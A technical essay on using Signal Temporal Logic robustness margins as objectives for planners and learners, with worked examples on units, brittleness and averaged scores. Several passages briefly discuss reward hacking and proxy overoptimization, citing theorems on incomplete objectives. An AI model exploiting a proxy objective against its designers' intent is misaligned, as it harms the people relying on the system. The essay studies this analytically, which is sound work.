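# Maximizing the Margin of a Specification versus Satisfying It: Signal Temporal Logic Robustness as an Objective

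## Signal Temporal Logic and its robustness score

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what a robot, vehicle or other controlled system must do over time, such as stay below a certain speed or reach a place before a deadline. A run of the system either satisfies the specification or violates it. STL also defines a robustness score, or margin, which is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when it doesn't. The further the run is from the boundary between the two, the larger the score's magnitude. Planning and learning programs often search for the behavior with the highest score. Under the rule "speed is at most 15 m/s", a car at 14 m/s and a car at 5 m/s both comply, but the first scores 1 and the second 10, so a search for the highest score will slow the car down even when it already complies. When does this extra incentive lead to extreme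 or brittle behavior, and what can a designer use instead?

### Signals, predicates and operators

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL as a language for monitoring, which means checking a record of a system's behavior against its requirements. The record is a signal, which gives the values of the measured quantities, such as position and speed, at each moment. The simplest conditions on a signal are predicates. A predicate applies a function μ to the values at one moment and is true when the result is at least zero. For example, "speed is at most 15 m/s" becomes 15 − v ≥ 0. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example of a robot that must stay within range of a Wi-Fi router, where μ is the radius of the range minus the robot's distance from the router.

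Formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with temporal operators that carry a time interval. At a time t, "always in [a, b]" requires its condition at every moment from t + a to t + b, and "eventually in [a, b]" requires it at one or more of those moments. "φ until ψ in [a, b]" requires ψ at some moment in the interval and φ at every moment before that. (Definitions differ slightly on whether φ must still hold at the instant when ψ starts.) The intervals matter in practice because an "eventually" with no deadline puts no limit on how long a client may have to wait, as Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*. When a recorded signal ends, their convention is that "eventually" fails if its condition has not yet occurred, and "always" holds if nothing has broken it.

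STL operators can be nested. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) considers a vehicle that must visit regions A and B every three minutes during a ten-minute mission. The STL formula places both "eventually in [0, 3], in A" and "eventually in [0, 3], in B" inside "always in [0, 7]". The outer interval ends at minute 7 because the last three-minute window starts then and ends at minute 10.

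### Computing the score

The standard score follows the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ on a given signal at time t. The rules, as Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, set them out, are these:

- predicate μ ≥ 0: the value of μ at time t
- not φ: −ρ(φ, t)
- φ and ψ: min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- φ or ψ: max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- always in [a, b], φ: the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
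- eventually in [a, b], φ: the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same t′
- φ until ψ in [a, b]: the maximum, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ )

The score of the whole signal is its score at time 0. Because "and" and "always" both take a minimum, this score reflects the signal's worst moment. Researchers have since proposed other scores, some of which average over time.

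In a small worked example, a car must always keep its speed at or below 15 m/s from 0 to 4 seconds, and must eventually, between 2 and 4 seconds, be at least 45 m down the road. Its run is sampled five times.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Position (m) | 0 | 11 | 24 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 − speed | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Position − 45 | −45 | −34 | −21 | −7.5 | 4.5 |

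The "always" part scores min(5, 3, 1, 2, 4) = 1. The "eventually" part uses only the last three samples and scores max(−21, −7.5, 4.5) = 4.5. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the run scores 1, and the negation of the specification scores −1. If the specification instead required speed to stay at or below 15 m/s "until" the car passes 45 m, at some time between 2 and 4 seconds, the three candidate times would score −21, −7.5 and min(4.5, 1) = 1, and the maximum would again be 1.

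The last step of the main calculation compared 1 m/s with 4.5 m, with no rule for reconciling the units. If the engineer records position in kilometers, the 4.5 becomes 0.0045, and so does the score of the whole run. The score's sign stays the same, but its size depends on how the engineer writes the predicates.

In the example of Aksaray and colleagues, a vehicle moves along a line on which region A lies between 5 and 6 and region B between 1 and 2. No run can score more than 0.5, because the middle of each region is only 0.5 from its edges. The satisfying run that they plot scores 0.35. A second run misses region B in the first three minutes and scores −1.

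### What the sign and the size mean

A score is sound if its sign always agrees with whether the signal satisfies the formula. Donzé and colleagues state that, for the standard score, a positive value implies that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative value implies that it does not. This follows from how the score is computed. "And" and "always" take a minimum, which is positive exactly when all its terms are. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum, which is positive when at least one term is. "Not" changes the sign, which swaps true and false. A score of exactly zero does not show whether the formula is satisfied. At x = 5, the conditions x < 5 and x ≤ 5 both score zero, but the first is false and the second is true. Some papers, including *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020), count zero as satisfied by convention.

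*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gave the size of the score a definite meaning early on. It uses Metric Temporal Logic, a close relative of STL. Its example specification requires a signal that drops below −10 to rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy it, but one does so only barely, and a little bounded noise makes that one fail. A yes-or-no verdict is the same for both, so Fainekos and Pappas defined the robustness degree of a signal as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite truth value, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. Every signal inside a tube of that radius around the original has the same truth value. For the car above, every speed and position reading could be wrong by anything less than 1 and the true run would still satisfy the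 specification.

Computing that distance exactly requires knowing the set of all signals that satisfy the formula, which is rarely practical. The recursive rules give a lower bound instead, and Fainekos and Pappas show how it can differ from the true distance. Suppose a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires its value at every moment to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal can change by any amount less than 2 and still satisfy the formula. The recursive score is only 1, because the rules treat the ranges separately and 0 is at a depth of 1 in each. For satisfied formulas that use only "and" and "always" (with any "not" applied directly to a predicate), the score equals the true distance. With "or", "eventually" and "until", it may be less than the true distance but never more.

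That guarantee holds only if each elementary condition evaluates to a distance, as in Fainekos and Pappas. This requirement is easy to lose in practice because the usual STL definition allows any function μ. For example, writing the speed rule as 2(15 − v) ≥ 0 instead of 15 − v ≥ 0 doubles its score, but the car tolerates no more error than before. The guarantee also covers only errors in the signal's values, not delays, which are the subject of a separate notion called time robustness.

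Fainekos and Pappas also explain that if disturbances can push a system's signal at most δ away from the planned one, and the planned signal has a score above δ, then every signal that can occur satisfies the specification. This is a strong argument for having some margin but a much weaker one for maximizing it, because raising the score further above δ gives no more protection against those disturbances. A larger margin is justified only if disturbances might push the signal further than δ.

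### From measurement to objective

In monitoring, the score describes a run that has already happened. Donzé and colleagues proposed using it to judge how severe a malfunction is and to increase confidence in tests that cover only some of the possible cases. Their algorithm computes it in time proportional to the number of samples. In *Toward Systems Biology*, Donzé called it a "numerical margin" and used it to search for parameter values under which a biological model satisfies a property robustly. Using the same score to choose a system's actions was a small extension of this search.

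In control and reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it has observed. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know these probabilities. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A score that exists only once the run is complete is hard to turn into such step-by-step rewards. If a model of the system is available, a planner can instead predict the result of a sequence of actions before taking any of them. Model predictive control does this repeatedly. It finds the best sequence over a limited horizon, carries out the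 first action, and plans again from the resulting state.

With a specification φ and its score ρ, a designer can set such an agent at least three different tasks:

1. Satisfy φ as a constraint: minimize a cost J, such as energy or time, subject to ρ(φ) ≥ δ, where δ is a required margin of zero or a little more.
2. Maximize satisfaction probability: choose the policy π with the highest Pr( run under π satisfies φ ).
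3. Maximize expected robustness: choose the policy π with the highest E[ ρ(φ) ], the average score over the runs that π produces.

*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) is a recent example of the constraint form. The method breaks a specification into implicants, each a set of predicates at particular times. Meeting every predicate in one implicant is enough to satisfy the specification. The car's specification has three implicants, which combine all five speed conditions with the position condition at 2, 3 and 4 seconds respectively. A run has margin δ exactly when every predicate in at least one implicant reaches δ. In the table's run, every predicate in the third implicant reaches δ = 1. The planner also computes a smoothed robustness score and weighs it against cost, but only to decide which implicants to try first and to give the optimizer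 a starting point.

Aksaray and colleagues posed the second and third tasks, maximizing satisfaction probability and maximizing expected robustness, as two ways of enforcing the same specification. In a system without randomness, every satisfying run has satisfaction probability 1, so the second objective scores these runs equally, while the third ranks them by margin. With randomness, the two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy scores 1 on every run, and another scores 20 on one run in ten and −1 on the other nine. The second policy has the higher average, 1.1, but violates the specification 90% of the time. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, do not optimize expected robustness because it can favor policies with high scores on a few runs and frequent violations on the rest. They maximize satisfaction probability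 and report expected robustness only as an additional measure.

Designers adopted the score mostly because a yes-or-no signal is a poor guide for a search. If an early attempt gets the car to 30 m in four seconds and a later one gets it to 40 m, both fail, and a reward for satisfaction alone gives them both nothing. The score of the position requirement gives partial credit, rising from −15 to −5. It also usually has a gradient, meaning that a small change in the controls produces a small change in the score, so the optimizer has a direction to follow, whereas a true-or-false reward is flat almost everywhere. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore describe robustness scores as a general form of reward shaping, which means designing rewards to guide a learner toward its goal. This guidance matters most while the run still violates the specification, but the score can keep rising above zero, once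 the specification is satisfied.

A second motive for using STL was to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward through behavior that its designers did not want. Hand-written rewards invite this, so Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) turned to STL in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They learned a model of each system from data and used model predictive control to maximize the robustness score. In one task, the specification required a cart balancing a pole to stay within 0.1 of the center of the track and keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical at all times. The score cannot exceed 0.1, and it reaches that value only if the cart never leaves the exact center, which is far stricter than the specification requires. In another task, a car had to climb out of a valley and eventually pass the point x = 0.4. Kapoor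 and colleagues counted any positive score as success in this task, although their planner still maximized the score.

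## What mathematics says an agent maximizing the margin will do

The cart in the last example gets its full score only at the exact center of the track. A similar result holds for any specification that requires a signal to stay inside a region. If each predicate measures the distance to one edge, the worst-moment score is the signal's smallest distance to any edge over time. The highest score therefore goes to a signal that stays at the point farthest from its nearest edge, although any signal that stays inside the region satisfies the specification.

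### The deepest point and its price

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, give an example in a related logic that is more expressive than STL and has the same kind of score. After a switch turns on, a signal must settle within 10 time units and then stay within 0.5 of some constant level, which can be any value, for 8 more. The score is 0.5 minus half the gap between the signal's highest and lowest values over the best 8-unit window. A signal that varies over a range of 0.8 in that window meets the requirement with a score of 0.1, while the maximum score of 0.5 requires a signal that is perfectly flat throughout the window.

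Maximizing the margin can worsen something that the specification leaves out, such as path length. Suppose a small robot must follow a corridor around a quarter-circle bend without touching the walls, which lie 8 m and 12 m from the center of the circle. Its margin is its smallest distance from either wall. The largest possible margin is 2 m, and the robot achieves it by following the arc midway between the walls, which is 15.7 m long. The shortest path with a margin of m meters is the arc at radius 8 + m, whose length is (π/2)(8 + m), so each extra 10 cm of margin adds about 16 cm of travel. With a margin of 0.5 m, the shortest path is only 13.4 m long.

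Let J*(δ) be the lowest cost of any run whose margin is at least δ. For every system and every cost function, J*(δ) never falls as δ rises, because raising δ can only rule out runs. An agent that maximizes the margin works at the largest achievable δ, where J* is highest. Its run may have a cost even higher than J*, since the agent ignores cost when several runs tie for the best margin. How steeply J* rises depends on the example. In a straight corridor, the center line is no longer than any other parallel path, so following it adds no cost.

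Outside STL, *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) reports how a race-car planner performs when it keeps a reserve below the car's friction limit. The median time over a stretch of track was 10.50 seconds with no reserve, 10.62 seconds in two versions with one, and 10.67 seconds in the most cautious version. Steering effort fell as the reserve grew, so adding margin does not make every measure worse.

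The benefit of extra margin depends on the disturbances. Fainekos and Pappas showed that a score above d protects against any disturbance of size at most d. If the robot never drifts more than 0.3 m off its path, the 13.4 m path is already safe, and the remaining 1.5 m of available margin adds no safety. If the drift has no hard limit, more margin always helps a little, but the gain shrinks fast. Suppose the drift at the riskiest moment follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The chance of hitting the nearer wall is then about 16% at a margin of 0.1 m, 1 in 740 at 0.3 m and 1 in 3.5 million at 0.5 m.

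The agent still should not ignore margin altogether. If it minimizes path length subject only to satisfaction, it hugs the inner wall, and its path is 12.6 m long with practically zero margin. Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*, note that at a score of exactly zero, arbitrarily small perturbations of the signal can change whether it satisfies the formula. An optimizer that isn't rewarded for margin will tend to use it all up whenever doing so improves its objective. Bare satisfaction is therefore brittle too, and making the agent indifferent among satisfying runs does not fix the problems with maximization. Requiring a margin slightly above d avoids both problems if the designer knows d. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) formulates planning this way, minimizing control effort subject to a required margin.

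### How units decide the optimum

"Farthest from every edge" has a clear meaning only when all the distances share a unit. Suppose a car must always keep its speed at or below 15 m/s and must eventually, within 60 seconds, be at least 600 m down the road. It drives at a constant speed v from position 0. Every v from 10 to 15 satisfies the specification. With distance in meters the score is

min( 15 − v, 60v − 600 ).

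As v increases, the first term falls and the second rises, so the score is highest where they are equal. They are equal when 61v = 615, or v ≈ 10.08, which gives a score of 4.92. With distance in kilometers, the second term becomes 0.06v − 0.6, and the terms are equal at v = 15.6 / 1.06 ≈ 14.72, which gives a score of 0.28. Changing the unit does not change the road, the car or the set of satisfying runs.

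| How the engineer measures the margins | Best speed (m/s) | Time to reach 600 m (s) | Slowdown that breaks the specification | Speedup that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in m/s, distance in meters | 10.08 | 59.5 | 0.8% | 49% |
| Speed in m/s, distance in kilometers | 14.72 | 40.8 | 32% | 1.9% |
| Each margin divided by its threshold | 12.00 | 50.0 | 17% | 25% |

In general, if one meter equals k distance units, the best speed is (15 + 600k) / (1 + 60k). As k increases, this speed falls from near 15 toward 10, so an engineer could make any speed strictly between 10 and 15 optimal by choosing a suitable unit.

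The table also shows that the run with the highest score can be brittle. At 10.08 m/s, a car that runs 1% slow for the whole trip misses the deadline. This does not contradict the guarantee of Fainekos and Pappas, because by the 60th second the car is 6 m behind its plan, which is more than the score of 4.92 covers. The run is brittle because the score gives an error of 1 m/s in speed the same weight as an error of 1 m in position, even though a small error in speed grows into a large one in position. If the main threat is a constant error in speed, the safest choice is 12.5 m/s, which tolerates being off by 20% in either direction.

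The same mechanism applies beyond this example. Multiplying a predicate's function by a positive constant never changes which runs satisfy the specification, but it can move the point where two margins are equal. The optimum does not change only in special cases, for instance when the formula has a single predicate or when one run maximizes every predicate at once.

Researchers who test controllers call this the scale problem. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) discusses it for falsification, the search for a run that violates a specification. In the paper's example, a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and 50 km/h these are 1,000 and 30, so modest changes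 in speed do not affect the score. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour turns the 1,000 into 60,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing minimum and maximum with sums and products does not solve the problem either.

Their own method keeps the two scores separate. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best, chooses one condition to work on at a time and measures progress relative to that condition's earlier values. Changing the units had almost no effect on the method. It suits falsification of an "and" because breaking one condition is enough, whereas a planner has to meet them all. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) addresses that harder task and identifies the scale problem as the main obstacle.

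Even with fixed units, logically equivalent formulas can give different scores. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) considers a rule that speed must stay below 50 km/h in third gear or lower and below 200 km/h otherwise. An engineer can write it as "(low gear and below 50) or (not low gear and below 200)", or as "(if low gear, below 50) and (if not low gear, below 200)". Take a car in second gear at 40 km/h, and score "low gear" as 3 minus the gear number. The first version scores max( min(1, 10), min(−1, 160) ) = 1, and the second scores min( max(−1, 10), max(1, 160) ) = 10. Shifting down would raise only the first score, and slowing down would raise only the second.

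The usual remedy is to make the margins dimensionless. Chalupa and colleagues observe that a score that mixes physical units has no direct physical interpretation, and they suggest normalizing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. This removes the dependence on units. If the engineer divides each margin in the speed example by its threshold, the best speed is 12 m/s whether the distances are in meters or kilometers. But the best speed now depends on which bounds the engineer chooses. With a top speed of 30 m/s and a road length of 1,800 m as the bounds, it is 12.5 m/s, and with a road length of 3,000 m it is 13.1 m/s. The engineer still has to decide how much speed margin is worth how much distance margin.

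Bortolussi and colleagues use two other normalizations, for a program that learns to predict scores. One passes each predicate's value through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The other subtracts each variable's sample mean and divides by its standard deviation. Squeezing reduced the predictor's median relative error on signals with three variables to 0.6%, compared with 4.5% for the ordinary score. It does not help a planner with the scale problem, because tanh is an increasing function. The smaller of two margins stays the smaller, and the best speed remains 10.08 in meters and 14.72 in kilometers. Standardization does shift the balance between the margins, but by an amount that depends on which runs the engineer sampled.

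### When the highest average comes with frequent failure

An agent that maximizes expected robustness can sacrifice satisfaction as well as resources, even with numbers less lopsided than those of the earlier policy that failed nine times in ten. Suppose policy A has a margin of 0.2 on every run, while policy B has a margin of 5 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The agent chooses B because its expected margin is 2.6, even though B violates the specification 40% of the time and A always satisfies it.

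| | Expected robustness | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.2 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.6 |

B's average margin is thirteen times A's, but B violates the specification in two runs out of five. If B succeeded with probability p instead, its average would be 6p − 1, which is higher than A's whenever p exceeds 0.2. Squeezing the margins with tanh still leaves B ahead, with averages of about 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. Capping each margin at 0.2 would put A ahead.

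If no run can score above M, a policy's average robustness sets a lower bound on its probability of satisfying the specification. Failures contribute nothing positive to the average, so expected robustness is at most M times the satisfaction probability, and the satisfaction probability is at least the average divided by M. When M is high, the average is a poor guide to how often a policy succeeds. With M = 5, B's average of 2.6 guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 52%. A's average of 0.2 guarantees only 4%, although A never fails.

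Even when scores have a low upper bound, maximizing their average can favor a policy that never satisfies the specification, because violations may have no lower bound. In the settling example of Chalupa and colleagues, no score exceeds 0.5, but scores can be negative without limit. Suppose one policy scores 0.5 on 99 runs out of 100 and −100 on the other, for an average of about −0.5. A policy that scores −0.1 on every run has a higher average but never satisfies the specification. Someone who fears rare large violations might reasonably choose the second policy, but that choice depends on the severity of violations, which is not part of the yes-or-no requirement.

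Rescaling by a positive constant cannot make expected robustness and satisfaction probability agree, and how often they conflict in practice depends on which policies are available. Bozkurt and colleagues maximize satisfaction probability instead of expected robustness, but they still give margin a role by modeling random perturbations of the predicates and accounting for them in the satisfaction probability. Extra margin is then valuable only insofar as it makes satisfaction more likely, which fits the comparison of margin with disturbance size in the corridor.

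### What an incomplete specification leaves exposed

If the engineer in the speed example forgets the arrival condition, the score is 15 − v, which is highest at v = 0, so the car satisfies the rule by never moving. Every run that satisfied the full rule also satisfies the shorter one, including those at 12 m/s, but a maximizer picks the run that makes no progress toward the omitted goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's objective mentions only J of them, with J less than L. They make these assumptions:

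- The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. In effect, all attributes draw on a shared budget.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The robot's objective is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute that it mentions.

Their first theorem states that if the optimization converges to some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and spend the freed budget on a mentioned one. This would raise its objective, so the state would not be optimal.

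The second theorem gives a condition under which such a state is bad for the person. Suppose, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning here that moving far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than u. Then, for any u and any incomplete objective, optimization ends with utility at or below u if the lower bound of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show the converse, so compactness is necessary as well as sufficient.

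The proviso about lower bounds can determine whether maximizing a proxy does harm. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y, where true utility is x + y and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither feature below 0. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximizes x alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from (3, 3), it lowers utility from 6 to 4.25, but starting from (2, 2), it raises utility from 4 to 4.25. If y could fall to −10 instead, the agent would end with a utility of about −5.7 from either start. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though overoptimization can clearly do harm under such functions. Without compactness, the first theorem supports the more modest conclusion that the agent's optimum is not one of the truly best states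 if none of those states has all the unmentioned features at their minimum.

The theorems do not apply directly to the worst-moment score, because a minimum is not strictly increasing in each of its terms. Raising a term that is not the smallest leaves the minimum unchanged. The first proof is easy to repair by having the robot use the freed budget to raise all the mentioned attributes a little, rather than just one, which raises the minimum. So for a specification built from "and" and "always", the conclusion still holds if the margins are the mentioned attributes and the other assumptions are still met.

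The assumption most likely to fail is the shared budget. In the full speed example, with distance in meters, no amount of fuel gets the score above 4.92, because one condition favors a higher speed and the other a lower one. The balancing cart also cannot score above 0.1. A maximizer worsens an omitted attribute only while doing so still increases the margin. Beyond that point it gains nothing by worsening the attribute further, though it still has no reason to protect it.

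An objective can include every attribute and still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attainable combinations of attributes are bounded and considers the frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. It proves that if some frontier point has a utility of η or less, then some continuous objective that increases strictly in every attribute drives the expected utility to η or below as optimization grows stronger. In the paper's restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still give up satisfaction entirely. The choice of units in the speed example has a similar effect, since each speed strictly between 10 and 15 is optimal for some unit. The theorem establishes that bad objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues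 stress that it does not estimate how likely a designer is to end up with one.

Other later results vary in strength. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) contains a proof that a policy optimal for an incomplete reward is strictly suboptimal for the full one when the missing part makes a different action better. That could mean a small loss or a large one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a very capable agent is to maximize it safely. Their lower bound is

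(1/p) × D( V†, w ).

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. V† is the safety threshold, and w is the average true value from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half that value's standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case those of two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and w. With p at one in a million, V† = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

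A short STL formula contains far fewer bits than that, but the comparison is unfair to STL because the theorem assumes that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In most control problems, similar runs have similar values, and a single predicate sorts infinitely many of them correctly. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to groups of outcomes that share a value, but still assume independence between groups.

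They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose the agent does not fully maximize its objective and instead incurs a penalty for moving away from a set of baseline policies, the best ones available without any information. If those policies can differ in true value, for any information budget, however small, some objective within the budget combined with some strength of optimization does better than the baseline.

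## Proofs about scores that average, smooth or cap the margin

The worst-moment score depends on one condition at one moment. The car in the first example had speed margins of 5, 3, 1, 2 and 4 and a position margin of 4.5, so its run scored 1. If the car had covered a few more meters without exceeding 14 m/s, the run would still have scored 1. Improving one condition leaves the score unchanged when another has the smallest margin, an effect Varnai and Dimarogonas call shadowing. The effect is worst when several conditions tie. If a run violates five conditions by 1 each and a learner fixes four of them, the score stays at −1, so trial and error provides no signal of progress.

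Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, distinguish two forms of the problem. "Masking" means that only one part of the formula affects the score, and "locality" means that only one moment does. They argue that locality makes solutions brittle to noise, since a planner that must eventually visit a region gets the maximum score for touching its center at a single instant.

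Most proposed replacement scores therefore let every margin count. But shadowing prevents an optimizer from making up for a thin margin with thick ones, because raising the thick ones further does not raise the score. Every continuous score that removes shadowing gives up this protection. Suppose two conditions both have a margin of 1, and raising one margin to 1.5 raises the score. By continuity, the other margin can then drop very slightly below 1 and the score will still be higher than it was at the start, even though the smallest margin has shrunk.

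### Six properties that a score for "and" cannot comfortably combine

Varnai and Dimarogonas study the "and" operator alone, because the others follow from it. "Or" is "and" with the signs changed before and after, and "always" is "and" applied to many moments. Write A(ρ₁, …, ρ_M) for the score of an "and" of M conditions with margins ρ₁ to ρ_M. They list six desirable properties:

1. Soundness: A is at least zero exactly when every margin is.
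2. Idempotence and commutativity: if all margins equal ρ, then A = ρ, and the order of the margins does not matter.
3. Weak smoothness: A is continuous, and its gradient is continuous wherever a single margin is the smallest.
4. Shadow-lifting: when all margins equal the same nonzero number, A has a positive slope in each of them.
5. Boundedness: A lies between the smallest and the largest margin.
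6. Scale invariance: multiplying all margins by the same positive number multiplies A by that number.

The minimum has every property except shadow-lifting. (Varnai and Dimarogonas also list it as failing weak smoothness, but it passes under their definition because its only kinks are where margins tie for the minimum.) Scale invariance does not solve the units problem in the speed example, because the engineer there rescales only one of the two margins.

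Their first result is that no score A for "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. The proof needs only two conditions, with margins ρ₁ and ρ₂. For any positive ρ₂, soundness makes A negative when ρ₁ is just below zero and at least zero when ρ₁ reaches zero, so A(0, ρ₂) = 0 by continuity. The slope of A in ρ₂ at (0, 0) is therefore zero, and swapping the two conditions shows that the slope in ρ₁ is zero there too. If A were smooth at (0, 0), its rate of change in every direction would be a combination of these two slopes, and therefore zero. But A(ε, ε) = ε by idempotence, so A must grow at a rate of 1 when both margins rise together.

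Weak smoothness avoids this contradiction by allowing a kink where margins tie for the minimum. All six properties are then compatible, but only at the cost of monotonicity, the natural requirement that improving a condition never lowers the score. The argument has three steps:

- Fix ρ₂ = 1 and let ρ₁ = r pass through zero. Boundedness gives A(r, 1) ≥ r. For negative r, soundness also makes A negative, so A(r, 1)/r is at most 1. For positive r, the same ratio is at least 1. Weak smoothness requires the slopes on the two sides to agree, so the slope at zero is exactly 1.
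- By scale invariance, A(−1, R) = R × A(−1/R, 1). As R grows, −1/R approaches zero, where the slope is 1, so A(−1/R, 1) is close to −1/R and A(−1, R) approaches −1.
- By shadow-lifting, A(−1, ρ) rises above −1 when ρ rises slightly above −1. Since it returns to −1 for very large ρ, it must fall somewhere in between.

Varnai and Dimarogonas then construct a score with all six properties. Let m be the smallest margin and let rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. With a parameter ν > 0, the score is

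- if m > 0: Σ ρᵢ e^(−νrᵢ) / Σ e^(−νrᵢ)
- if m < 0: Σ m e^(rᵢ) e^(νrᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ)
- if m = 0: 0.

The fall occurs at ν = 3, the value in their simulations. If one condition's margin stays at −1 while the other's improves, the score rises from −1 to about −0.923 when the second margin reaches −0.63, then drops to −0.970 at 0 and −0.998 at 1. A learner that cannot fix the first condition would score higher by leaving the second violated at −0.63 than by meeting it.

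Among satisfying runs, this score stays close to the minimum margin. Margins of 0.95 and 1.5 score 1.03, which is higher than the score for margins of 1 and 1, even though their minimum is lower. But with two conditions and ν = 3, the score never exceeds the smaller margin by more than about 9%, which limits how much worst-moment margin an optimizer can give up to raise the score.

Later work has checked parts of the theory by computer. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) supplies a missing part of the shadow-lifting proof and proves soundness for a fragment of the logic, but leaves negation unresolved. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) proves that the score for "and" approaches the minimum as ν grows.

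### Scores that average or accumulate

The simplest way to make a score depend on every time step is to average. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) puts an average-space score into the cost function of a model predictive controller. This kind of score replaces the minimum over an "always" interval with an average over the time steps. If the specification contains no "or", the planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

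An average is not sound, because it can be positive even when the specification is violated. If the car's speed at 2 seconds were 16 m/s instead of 14, its speed margins would be 5, 3, −1, 2 and 4, which average 2.6 although the car breaks the limit. An optimizer that maximizes the average can offset a brief violation with large margins at other times. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that users of the average-space score therefore have to enforce satisfaction with separate constraints.

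The arithmetic-geometric mean score restores soundness by using different formulas for satisfying and violating runs. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first scale each signal to the range from −1 to 1 and score a predicate as half the distance to its threshold. For margins η₁ to η_m, the rules are:

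- "and", every margin positive: [(1 + η₁) × … × (1 + η_m)]^(1/m) − 1
- "and", otherwise: the sum of the negative margins divided by m
- "or", at least one margin positive: the sum of the positive margins divided by m
- "or", otherwise: 1 − [(1 − η₁) × … × (1 − η_m)]^(1/m)

"Always" follows the rules for "and", and "eventually" follows the rules for "or", with time steps in place of conditions. The score is sound because it uses one formula for satisfying runs, which gives only positive values, and another for violating runs, which never gives positive values. The score is also monotone. This does not contradict the theorem above, because the score lacks weak smoothness and scale invariance.

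Suppose one run has margins {0.1, 10, 10, 10, 10} and another has {3, 3, 3, 3, 3}. The uneven run scores (1.1 × 11⁴)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 5.94, and the even run scores 3. The uneven run scores higher even though a disturbance of 0.2 could make it violate the specification, while the even run would still satisfy it under any disturbance below 3. Dividing every margin by 10, to fit the range required by the method, gives scores of 0.745 and 0.3, so the ranking is the same.

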